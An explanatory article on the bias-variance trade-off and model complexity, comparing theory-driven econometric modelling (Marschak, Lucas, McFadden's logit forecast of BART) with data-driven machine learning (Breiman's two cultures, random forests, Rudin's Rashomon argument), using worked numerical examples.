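# Model complexity and generalisation in theory-driven and data-driven prediction

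## What bias and variance are, and why a flexible model can predict worse

In statistics and machine learning, generalisation is a model's accuracy on cases that were not used to fit it. It depends on the model's complexity. A model too rigid to follow the real pattern in the data predicts badly, and one flexible enough to follow everything in the data often does too, because some of what it follows is chance variation. Statisticians, econometricians and machine-learning researchers all face this problem, but they disagree about how much of a model's structure theory should determine before fitting.

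A model here is a rule that turns inputs, such as the floor area and age of a house, into a prediction of an outcome, such as its price. Most models have parameters, which are numbers the rule does not specify, such as the slope and intercept of a straight line. Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that the predictions come close to the known outcomes in a sample, called the training data. Training error is the average error on that sample, and test error is the average error on new cases.

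A model with a low training error can still predict new cases poorly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of a physicist who pulls objects of different weights over a rough surface and records the force each one needs. The points lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, giving a training error of zero, while the line misses most of them slightly. The physicist would still choose the line and attribute the misses to measurement error. If that is right, the curve overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample and predicts new cases less accurately as a result. But the physicist cannot tell from the sample alone, and if the curve were the real relation, the line would predict worse.

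In a second example from the same paper, the damage can be calculated. Every case, whatever its input, has a 90 per cent chance of the label "plus" and a 10 per cent chance of "minus". The best possible rule always answers "plus" and errs on 10 per cent of cases. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case, makes no training errors, since each training case is its own nearest neighbour. On new cases it errs about 18 per cent of the time, because it copies a "minus" when the true label is "plus" with probability 0.1 × 0.9, and the reverse with probability 0.9 × 0.1. A larger sample does not reduce this error, but a majority vote among the nearest 100 cases brings it back close to 10 per cent.

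Any claim about new cases needs some assumption that ties them to the old ones. The data-generating process is whatever produces the observations, including how inputs arise and how outcomes depend on them. Standard theory represents it as a single fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of input and outcome, and assumes that the training cases and the new cases are all independent draws from it. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe for handwritten digits from many different writers. It fails in drug discovery, where chemists pick by hand the few compounds they can afford to test, and for time series whose behaviour changes. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes it as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

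### The decomposition of squared error

Under the i.i.d. assumption, the expected error of a fitting method splits exactly into three parts. The outcome at an input x is y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average outcome at x and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂(x) be the method's prediction after it is fitted to a sample of n cases. This prediction depends on the sample, so let m(x) be its average over all samples of n cases that the data-generating process could have produced.

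The error on a new case is then a sum of three pieces:

y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring it gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. The noise in the new case has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, which removes both products that contain ε. In the remaining product, f(x) − m(x) is a constant, and m(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero because m(x) is by definition the average of f̂(x). What remains is

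E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + E[(f̂(x) − m(x))²]

or, in words, expected squared error equals irreducible noise plus squared bias plus variance. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one possible sample to another. The expectation E runs over training samples of fixed size n and over the noise in the new outcome, with the input x held still; a further average over inputs gives a single figure for the method. Noise sets a floor that no model can get under, since the same inputs can lead to different outcomes.

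Suppose the true value at some input is 10, and there are four equally likely training samples. A rigid method fitted to each sample predicts 8, 8, 9 and 7. Its average prediction is 8, so its squared bias is 4. Its variance is 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 4.5. A flexible method predicts 6, 14, 10 and 10. Its average prediction is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 8, which makes its expected squared error larger than the rigid method's.

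Bias and variance are therefore properties of a method at a given sample size. An analyst cannot determine them from a single fitted model, because one sample gives one f̂(x) and not m(x). The error splits into this sum under squared error and some other measures of loss, but the count of right and wrong classifications has no equally simple decomposition.

The idea is older than machine learning. The statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle" between bias and variance in the early 1950s. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied the decomposition to neural networks, which are flexible models made of layers of simple connected units. Researchers at the time hoped that such networks would learn hard tasks from examples, without built-in knowledge. Geman and colleagues argued that "the price to pay for achieving low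 bias is high variance", and that a machine versatile enough to learn almost anything would need impractically large training sets.

They measured both quantities by simulation, where the truth is known and new samples are easy to generate. Each task was to tell whether a point in a rectangle lay above or below a wavy line, and they trained each method on 100 separate samples of 100 points. When a point's position determined its class exactly, averaging over two or three nearest neighbours gave the lowest error. When they blurred the boundary at random, the best number rose to eight or nine. Neural networks showed the same pattern, with 15 hidden units (the units between input and output) doing best on the clean task and a single hidden unit doing best on the blurred one. Because the wavy line and the sample size were the same throughout, the noise alone moved the best choice towards the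 more rigid model.

### A false model that predicts better

The decomposition implies that a false model can predict better than a true one, as in the following example. Suppose an outcome depends linearly on several predictors, with noise of variance 1. One predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, is uncorrelated with the others, and has a true coefficient of 0.1. A model without it is false, but should a forecaster include it?

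Leaving the predictor out makes each prediction miss by 0.1 times the predictor's value. The average squared miss is 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. This is the squared bias, and it is the same at every sample size.

Including the predictor means estimating its coefficient. The least-squares estimate, which minimises squared error on the training data, is right on average and has a variance of about 1/n. Each prediction includes the estimation error multiplied by the predictor's value, which adds about 1/n to the expected squared error. At n = 25 that is 0.04, four times the error added by leaving the predictor out, so the false model predicts better. The two models predict equally well at n = 100. At n = 400 including the predictor adds only 0.0025, so the true model predicts better.

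In the small sample (n = 25), the standard error of the estimated coefficient is 0.2, twice the true value. If the errors are normally distributed, about three samples in ten give the coefficient the wrong sign. A forecaster who includes the predictor therefore uses the right equation with a poorly estimated coefficient.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives the general condition, which comes from Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q predictors lowers the expected error when qσ² exceeds the sum, over the sample, of their squared contribution, counting only the part that the remaining predictors cannot reproduce. In the example, the condition is 1 > 0.01n, or n < 100. Omission therefore helps when the data are noisy, the true coefficients are small, the sample is small, the omitted predictors vary little, or the predictors are strongly correlated. If the weak predictor has a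 correlation of 0.9 with one that stays in the model, that predictor leaves only 19 per cent of the weak one's variation unexplained, and the sample size below which omission helps rises from 100 to about 526.

The right complexity therefore depends partly on the amount of data. For the same equation with the same true coefficient, a smaller model predicts better with 25 cases and a larger one with 400. The truest model does not always predict best, and Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that applied researchers should not conclude that the model with the better predictions is the truer one. According to Shmueli, someone who wants to explain tries to keep bias small so that the model represents the theory, while someone who wants to predict tries to keep the sum of squared bias and variance small and will accept a wrong model to do so.

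This does not favour flexible methods in general, since the false model that predicts better at n = 25 is the simpler of the two. Geman and colleagues make the same observation about whole families of methods: with a fixed training set, a rigid model can predict better than a flexible one even when the truth lies outside the rigid model's form. The example also assumes that the forecaster knows the true coefficient. Real forecasters don't, so they have to choose a model using the data, theory, or both.

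### The U-shaped curve

The same arithmetic gives the test error at each step as a modeller adds predictors one at a time. Suppose five uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, have true coefficients of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise variance is again 1. The modeller adds the strongest predictors first. Each missing predictor adds the square of its coefficient to the test error, and each included predictor adds 1/n.

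| Predictors in the model | Squared bias | Variance (n = 25) | Test error (n = 25) | Training error (n = 25) | Test error (n = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.550 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.305 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.150 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.065 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 1.030 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.025 |

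With 25 cases, test error falls as predictors are added, levels out at three or four, and then rises, even though the fifth predictor is truly related to the outcome. Training error keeps falling, and with three or more predictors it drops below the noise floor of 1 because least squares has begun to fit the noise in the sample. With 200 cases, test error is lowest for the full model. In practice, a modeller would not know the order in which to add the predictors, and choosing it from the data would add further variance.

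In the classical picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model complexity increases. Bias dominates when the model is too simple and underfits, and variance dominates when it is too complex and overfits. Textbooks usually explain the shape by saying that added flexibility at first reduces bias faster than it increases variance, but later reduces bias very little while variance keeps growing.

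The decomposition shows that error is a sum, and both parts of a sum can fall together, so it does not prove that the curve must look like this. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, makes this point and reviews the evidence method by method. Researchers have measured a clear trade-off for nearest neighbours, smoothing curves, decision trees and polynomials. An exact result for ordinary linear regression shows that variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as long as there is enough data to determine them all. Some theorems also put an upper limit on the test error of a class of models. This limit rises as the class gets richer, but a high limit does not show that the error itself is high.

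The original evidence for the rule that variance rises with model flexibility was weak for neural networks. In a second set of experiments, Geman and colleagues used 1,200 handwritten numerals with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random. Nearest neighbours gave the expected U-shaped error curve, but in the networks variance rose and then fell as hidden units were added. Geman and colleagues attributed the fall to training that had not converged and to their own choice to stop it early, and they kept the rule. Neal reads the same graph as evidence against the rule, since variance falls over roughly its last two thirds. Later work partly supports Neal, because test error falls a second time in some very large models, a pattern called double descent.

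### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theorists divide the error slightly differently. They start with the class of models a method can choose from, such as all straight lines or all networks of a given design. Approximation error is how much worse the best model in the class predicts than the best possible rule. Estimation error is how much worse the model the method picks from a finite sample predicts than the best model in the class. The two add up to the error in excess of the noise.

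Adding models to a class can lower its approximation error but never raise it. However, it also makes the best model in the class harder to find with the same data. Theorists call the richness of a class its capacity and measure it by the variety of data that the class could fit. Straight boundaries between two groups have less capacity than quadratic ones, and the class of all polynomial boundaries has infinite capacity.

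Brown and Ali (2024) prove in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias is not always the same as approximation error, nor variance the same as estimation error, although many authors, including von Luxburg and Schölkopf, treat them as the same. Approximation error depends on the best single model in the class, whereas bias depends on the average of all the models the method might have fitted, which may lie outside the class. The terms are equivalent for ordinary least squares, and so for the table above.

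Brown and Ali illustrate this with the regression stump, a model with one step and two levels. One sample gives a stump that jumps from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6, and another gives one that jumps from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. Their average has three levels, which no stump can have, and it may fit the truth better than any stump. When Brown and Ali grew decision trees on artificial data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six while the approximation error stayed above zero. Low bias is therefore poor evidence that a class of models contains the truth.

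Under the i.i.d. assumption, theorems relate estimation error to capacity and sample size, whatever the subject. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no comparable theorems exist for approximation error, which depends on choosing a suitable class and therefore on what the modeller already knows about the subject.

### Two traditions

Theory-driven and data-driven modellers differ mainly on how much to rely on such knowledge. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (Van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in one field, the statistical study of how people choose among options. Since the 1970s, the field has used models in which a theory of behaviour fixes the form of the equation. In the standard version, each person picks the option with the greatest utility, a numerical measure of how much the person values it, and the analyst estimates how much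 each attribute of an option contributes to its utility. General-purpose machine learning methods, such as neural networks and collections of decision trees, instead learn the form of the relation from the data.

Van Cranenburgh and colleagues find that the two traditions have much in common. Both rest on statistical theory, often with different words for the same thing ("estimation" in one is "training" in the other), and both face the challenge of balancing model complexity against generalisability. The researchers consider it a misconception among choice modellers that machine-learning models overfit more often than not. They also acknowledge that no sharp line separates the two traditions, partly because nobody has defined them clearly.

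The deeper difference is in how modellers judge a model. A theory-driven modeller compares specifications that come from rival theories of choice, selects the best, and then treats it as the true representation of the data. A coefficient measures the value of a shorter journey only if the equation and the theory behind it are correct, and the modeller relies on the same belief to justify predictions about untried policies. A data-driven modeller starts from the view, which van Cranenburgh and colleagues take from the statistician Leo Breiman, that the data-generating process is complex and at least partly unknowable. This modeller judges how truthful a model is by how accurately it predicts cases outside the training sample, and the only real assumption is that all the cases are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution.

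These standards can rank the same two models in opposite orders. With 25 cases and a true coefficient of 0.1, a modeller who wants the true equation has reason to keep the weak predictor, but one who wants low error on new cases has reason to drop it. Above 100 cases, both have reason to keep it.

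## The case for setting the structure before fitting

Theory-driven modellers start from the same decomposition of error. Each quantity estimated from the data adds variance, so analysts should build what they already know about the subject into the equation. They usually do this with a restriction, a condition that the model must satisfy whatever the data, such as a coefficient being zero or two coefficients being equal.

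Suppose a firm's output depends on its cost per unit and on a tax per unit. In theory the firm cares only about their sum, so a dollar of tax should reduce output by as much as a dollar of cost. Suppose also that cost and tax vary independently, and that each has variance 1, as does the noise. An analyst who estimates the two effects separately adds about 2/n to the expected squared error. An analyst who assumes they are equal estimates only one coefficient, on the sum, and adds about 1/n. If the theory is right, this assumption creates no bias, so with 25 cases it halves the added error from 0.08 to 0.04.

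The restriction matters even more if the tax has never changed. Past data then contain no information about the tax's effect, however flexible the model. With the restriction, a model can estimate that effect from past changes in cost. The economist Jacob Marschak made this argument in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), with a monopolist and an excise tax. Suppose the monopolist can sell q units at a price of 20 − q, has a unit cost of c and pays a unit tax of t. The most profitable output is then (20 − c − t)/2. If c has moved between 3 and 7 while t stayed at zero, the records show output falling by half a unit for each extra unit of cost. Tax affects output in the same way as cost, so a new tax of 2 on a firm with a cost of 4 should cut output from 8 to 7.

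Theory also makes it possible to interpret the fitted slope. With straight-line demand, output falls by 1/(2b) for each unit increase in cost, where b is the amount by which the price must drop to sell one more unit. A fitted slope of one half therefore implies that customers will buy one more unit if the price drops by 1. Marschak accepted that someone who expects the tax to stay as it was can forecast output from past output and ignore demand and cost.

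### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Marschak was building on Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Many regard it as the foundation of modern econometrics, although economists have read it in widely different ways (Hoover, 2012, *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*). Haavelmo describes a driver who measures how a car's top speed depends on the throttle on a flat, dry road. The result may be very accurate, and it is all the driver needs on that road. But it explains nothing about the engine, and it may fail as soon as some part of the car changes. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. The physics of combustion is more autonomous than the driver's throttle-speed curve, even if the curve fits the speed tests better.

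In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large macroeconomic models of the time for assuming that relations fitted under one policy would hold under another. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so these relations may shift when the policy changes. Lucas argued that economists should instead estimate the parameters of preferences and technology, such as how much people value leisure or how much a machine adds to output, because a new policy is less likely to alter them.

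One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation takes people by surprise:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades inflation has fluctuated around 2 per cent, and everybody expects 2 per cent. The data then lie along the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that wants unemployment of 3 per cent calculates from this line that it needs inflation of 6 per cent, and makes that its permanent policy. In the first year unemployment may fall to 3 per cent. Once people expect inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and the line has moved up to 8 − 0.5 × inflation. Neither a larger sample from the old period nor a test on held-out years from that period would have revealed the problem, because the old line predicts those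 years well.

Not everyone accepted the distinction behind this argument. In a 1960s discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be a parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x. The reply, apparently from the statistician Herman Wold, was that in the simplest equation, y = βx, the right-hand side can hardly be anything except that expected value. The two coincide when the equation contains everything that matters, but not in the Phillips curve example, where the coefficient stays at 0.5 after the policy changes while expected unemployment at 6 per cent inflation rises from 3 to 5 per cent.

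Even the 0.5 is only assumed to stay fixed when policy changes. In Lucas's own version it also shifts, because firms respond less to price changes when inflation is erratic. Calling a parameter structural means claiming that it would stay the same under policies nobody has tried, and the modeller has to defend that claim with theory.

### The random utility model and the BART forecast

This approach had its best-known success with a railway. Around 1970, transport planners mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and treat the flow of travellers between two zones as proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time. In a 2002 retrospective in ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden objected that such models leave out individual circumstances, such as whether a traveller has a car available, and are not useful for answering questions about a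 new rail line.

McFadden modelled single travellers instead. Each option j has a utility V_j + ε_j. The first part depends on things the analyst can measure, for example V_j = β₁ × minutes + β₂ × dollars. The second part covers everything else, including differences in taste. The traveller picks the option with the highest total. If the ε's are independent and all follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option j is

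P_j = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the multinomial logit model. Before looking at any data, the modeller has decided that people choose what they value most, that measured attributes add up to utility, that a minute counts the same on every option, and how the unmeasured part is distributed. The data determine only the β's.

Let β₁ be −0.04 and β₂ be −0.4, so that a traveller would pay ten cents to save a minute, or six dollars an hour. A car trip takes 30 minutes and costs $2, which gives V = −2.0. The bus takes 60 minutes and costs $1.75, which gives V = −3.1. The formula predicts that 75 per cent of travellers will go by car and 25 per cent by bus. If a train then opens that takes 45 minutes and costs $3.25, its V is also −3.1, and the predicted shares become 60 per cent for the car and 20 per cent each for the bus and the train. The forecast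 for the train comes entirely from how people traded time against money when choosing between the car and the bus.

McFadden tried this on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

| Way of getting to work | Actual share, 1975 | Forecast share | Forecast minus actual (percentage points) |
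|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Shared car | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Car, driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. BART's own first forecast of total ridership was similarly optimistic. It predicted 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual number was 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

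The near-perfect figure for BART was probably partly luck, since the model missed the share of people driving alone by four percentage points. McFadden wrote that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. The official figure was also weak competition, as McFadden described it as a loose gravity calculation with "a dollop of BART boosterism". We therefore cannot infer how a flexible learner would have done with the same survey. The episode is still good evidence that a structural model can forecast demand for something nobody has used.

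Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin set up a stricter test in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). The programme, PROGRESA, paid poor families whose children attended school. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 villages to enter the programme early and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and births without using data from families receiving the subsidy. They could still predict the subsidy's effects because children's wages varied. In the model, a family gives up a child's wage by sending the child to school, so a subsidy works much like a fall in that wage. The model's predictions tracked the effects measured in the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare subsidy schedules that Mexico had not tried, and found one that would raise schooling more at a similar cost.

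The experiment alone could not have ranked those schedules. This does not seem to be an isolated success. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites work by Gechter and colleagues in which structural models gave better advice than black-box methods on cash transfers in new contexts. Liang adds that economists do not yet know how broadly the result applies.

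### How theory-driven modellers limit complexity

Theory-driven modellers prefer few parameters, each with a role in the theory, and they insist on identification. A parameter is identified if no other value would produce the same distribution of data. In the logit model, adding 1 to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choice data can reveal only differences in utility, and the modeller has to fix one level by convention. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues explain that identification matters so much to choice modellers because, without it, a coefficient has no unambiguous meaning and the analyst cannot calculate its standard error or test it. The requirement also limits flexibility. An ordinary neural network fails it because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions.

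Modellers usually run a nested test to decide between a smaller model and a larger one that contains it. They fit both and take twice the gain in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data. If the models differ by a single restriction and that restriction is true, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 per cent of large samples. For example, if letting cost and tax have separate effects raises the log-likelihood by 1.5, the statistic is 3.0, which is below 3.84, so the modeller keeps the two effects equal. Information criteria, which include a penalty for each parameter, extend such comparisons to models that are not nested.

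Theory often gives the sign of an effect even when it does not give the size. With 25 cases, the estimated coefficient for the weak predictor in the earlier example is often negative, although the true one is positive. A modeller who knows that the effect is positive can replace every negative estimate with zero. This adds a little bias, but the error due to including the predictor falls from 0.04 to about 0.024. Leaving the predictor out gives a lower error still, 0.01.

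### Wrong restrictions

All this depends on the restriction being true, or nearly so. Suppose that a dollar of cost reduces output by 0.5 and a dollar of tax by only 0.3, perhaps because some firms evade the tax. A modeller who makes the effects equal will estimate about 0.4 for both. The squared bias is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and more data will not reduce it. With 25 cases the false restriction still helps, with a total added error of 0.06 against 0.08 for the unrestricted model. The errors are equal at 50 cases. With 1,000 cases the restricted model adds 0.021 and the unrestricted model only 0.002.

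Theorists reply that a sample large enough for the bias to matter is also large enough to detect it. With 1,000 cases, the gap between the two effects is more than four times its standard error, so a nested test would almost always reject the restriction. This is a good answer as long as the tax has varied. If it has not, theorists cannot test the restriction against the data, even though this is when they need the restriction most.

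The logit model contains a restriction of this kind. In the railway example, the car and the bus each lost a fifth of their users to the train. The formula forces the two shares to be equal, because the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the train is more like the bus than the car, most of its passengers will come from the bus and the forecast will be wrong. Modellers have responded with nested logit, which groups similar options, and mixed logit, which lets the β's differ from person to person.

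Relaxing the restriction can make some of a model's predictions worse. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) simulated consumers choosing among 24 products, so they knew the true response to every price. They fitted each model to the market shares in 100 noise-free markets and measured its error relative to a crude baseline. Mixed logit had a smaller error than plain logit on market shares (0.14 against 0.18) but a larger one on cross-price elasticities (0.42 against 0.27), which measure how one product's share responds to another's price. Nested logit also had a larger elasticity error than plain logit, at 0.39. Choosing between plain and mixed logit by fit would therefore have favoured the model with the less accurate elasticities.

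Another result from the same experiment is awkward for the theory-driven side. A neural network pretrained on synthetic tables scored 0.17 on the cross-price elasticities, and an AI agent that wrote and ran its own code scored 0.11, both better than any of the logit models. However, the test markets came from the same distribution as the training markets, and theorists claim an advantage mainly when the distributions differ.

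### Specification search

Theory seldom determines the whole equation, so the modeller tries many versions, a process van Cranenburgh and colleagues call "often ad hoc and subjective". Edward Leamer's *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983) made this process notorious among economists. Leamer took data on murders and executions in American states and varied the assumptions about which other variables belonged in the equation. Depending on the assumptions, the results implied that executions deter murder or the opposite. A reader who sees only the final equation cannot tell how many others the researcher discarded.

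Searching among candidate predictors adds flexibility that the parameter count does not include. Suppose a modeller tests 20 irrelevant, uncorrelated predictors and keeps the one with the largest estimated effect. The chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An irrelevant predictor chosen in advance adds about 1/n to the expected squared error, but the one selected from 20 adds more than 4.5/n in half of all samples. With 25 cases, that is 0.18 instead of 0.04. The published model shows only one extra coefficient, but that coefficient adds about as much variance as four or five chosen in advance.

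Leamer's remedy for specification searching was to report how much the conclusion changes across all the reasonable specifications. Another remedy, standard in machine learning, is to test the chosen equation on data that played no part in the search. A theory would also solve the problem if it ruled out most of the candidate equations beforehand, so it matters how many it really rules out.

### When a small model is a flexible one

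Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, found a way to measure this. They generate random data sets that obey only some minimal conditions, fit the model to each as closely as it will go, and average the errors. They then divide by the average error of a simple baseline on the same data:

restrictiveness = average error of the best-fitting version of the model / average error of the baseline

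If the baseline is a special case of the model, the result lies between 0 and 1. A model that scores 0 can fit anything, and one that scores 1 does no better than the baseline on random data. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data. A good theory scores high on both measures.

Their main case is cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value risks. The data are certainty equivalents, meaning the sure sum that a person considers as good as a lottery ticket, from 179 people and 25 lotteries with two prizes each. For a larger prize z₁ with probability p and a smaller prize z₂, the theory predicts a certainty equivalent C that satisfies

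C^α = w(p) z₁^α + [1 − w(p)] z₂^α, with w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The parameter α sets how curved the value of money is, γ sets how curved the weighting of probabilities is, and δ raises or lowers that weighting overall. When all three equal 1, the formula gives the lottery's expected value, which serves as the baseline. One lottery, which paid 20 Swiss francs with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing, had an expected value of 19 francs, but the average answer was 15.16. Changing any one parameter while the other two stay at 1 can reproduce that answer, with α at about 0.19, γ at about 0.39 or δ at about 0.16.

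Prospect theory achieved a completeness of 95 per cent on these data. Its restrictiveness was only 0.28, even though the random data only had to keep each answer between the two prizes and give better lotteries higher values. With its three parameters, the theory would have fitted almost any sensible pattern of answers fairly well, so its success is weak evidence that it describes how people think. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory with two parameters, had a restrictiveness of 0.47 and a completeness of 27 per cent. It ruled out more patterns than prospect theory did, but these included much of how people actually answered.

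Restrictiveness also depends on the task. Prospect theory's restrictiveness score rose to 0.57 on lotteries with three prizes and 0.83 on lotteries with six, so a good fit would be more informative on those tasks. Some small models are very restrictive. A one-parameter model of how people play unfamiliar games scored 0.97 and still achieved 73 per cent completeness. Theoretically detailed models are not always restrictive. For the take-up of small loans in 43 Indian villages, a four-parameter model of how news spreads through a social network was less restrictive and less complete than a regression on one measure of how well connected the village leaders were.

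Theorists have two replies. One is to remove the parameter that makes the model too flexible. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, which uses a wider range of simulated lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues fixed δ at 1, and restrictiveness rose from 0.123 to 0.584 with almost no loss of completeness.

The other reply is that nobody who holds prospect theory considers all parameter values equally plausible. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore drew the parameters from the range that earlier studies support and fitted nothing to the new data. With these parameters, prospect theory excluded most conceivable behaviour and kept 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted, while disappointment aversion kept 3 per cent. This is a strong defence of the theory as economists use it, but most of the restriction now comes from the parameter values,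 which earlier researchers obtained by fitting the equation to data.

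## The case for fitting flexibly and judging by unseen data

Data-driven modellers doubt that anyone can write down the right equation for a complicated process in advance. The best-known defence of this view is *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). Leo Breiman left academic probability theory and spent thirteen years as a consultant, where his work included predicting ozone levels in Los Angeles. When he returned to a university, he found that nearly every article in the leading statistics journals began by assuming a particular equation for the data. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture, 98 per cent of the profession by his estimate, specify how inputs, parameters and noise produce the outcome, then check whether the data are consistent with that account. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process as a black box and look for any rule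 that predicts its outputs from its inputs.

Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted equation describe the equation, and they apply to the world only if the equation resembles it. The usual checks are too weak to establish that resemblance. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relation, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by how many mistakes it made on new cases.

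He still wanted modellers to use what they know about the subject. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. His team studied the traces that chlorine leaves and used what it learned to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions as inputs. An algorithm then determined the form of the rule by building a decision tree from them, a branching sequence of questions that ends in a prediction. The agency had data on 30,000 compounds, of which the team kept back 5,000 for testing, and the tree was right about 95 per cent of the time.

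Breiman's main numerical example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, the two-outcome version of the logit model, used 19 medical variables and misclassified 17.4 per cent of the patients Breiman left out of the fitting. A random forest misclassified 12.3 per cent. It grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients and with a random choice of variables at each branch, and takes the majority prediction.

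The two methods also identified different variables as important. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised coefficients in the logistic regression, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest picked out variables 12 and 17, and with either one alone its error rate was only 14.3 per cent. Anyone who relied on the coefficients without checking the predictions would have chosen the less predictive variables.

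The example is less favourable to flexible methods than it looks. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone misclassified 15.7 per cent of patients, fewer than the regression on all 19 variables. Much of the full regression's poor performance was therefore probably due to variance, since 155 patients are too few to estimate 19 coefficients well. The forest also misclassified only about eight fewer patients than the full regression.

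### Many good models, and the price of accuracy

Many different models often predict about equally well. Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which four witnesses describe the same incident differently. With 30 candidate variables, about 140,000 five-variable equations are possible, and many of them may fit within 1 per cent of the best. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Two analysts can therefore each find an equation that passes every test and reach different conclusions about what drives the outcome.

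Someone who only wants predictions can turn this multiplicity to advantage by averaging. If each of B models has variance v, and the predictions of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B

In the earlier four-sample example, an unbiased flexible method with a variance of 8 had a larger error than a rigid method, whose error was 4.5. An average of 100 such flexible models, with a correlation of 0.25 between them, would still be unbiased and would have a variance of 2 + 0.06 = 2.06, so its error would be smaller than the rigid method's. Random forests work largely by averaging trees in this way, and choosing variables at random at each branch keeps the correlation between trees low.

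A vote among 100 trees is hard to interpret, but forests cut the error rate of a single tree from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising printed letters and from 17.1 to 6.2 per cent in recognising handwritten digits. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He concluded that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and advised analysts to seek accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

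Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's first observation undermines his second. When outcomes are noisy, many models perform about equally well, and the data are not enough to tell which is best. If this set of good models is large enough, it contains a complex model and all the models close to it. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones closely, so the set is likely to include a simple model too. The earlier table of five predictors shows a small version of this. The models with three and four predictors had the same test error with 25 cases, though the three-predictor model was slightly worse with 200.

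Rudin's evidence includes a comment by Bruce Hoadley, published with Breiman's paper. Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported that scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data in tables. When Rudin's own team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

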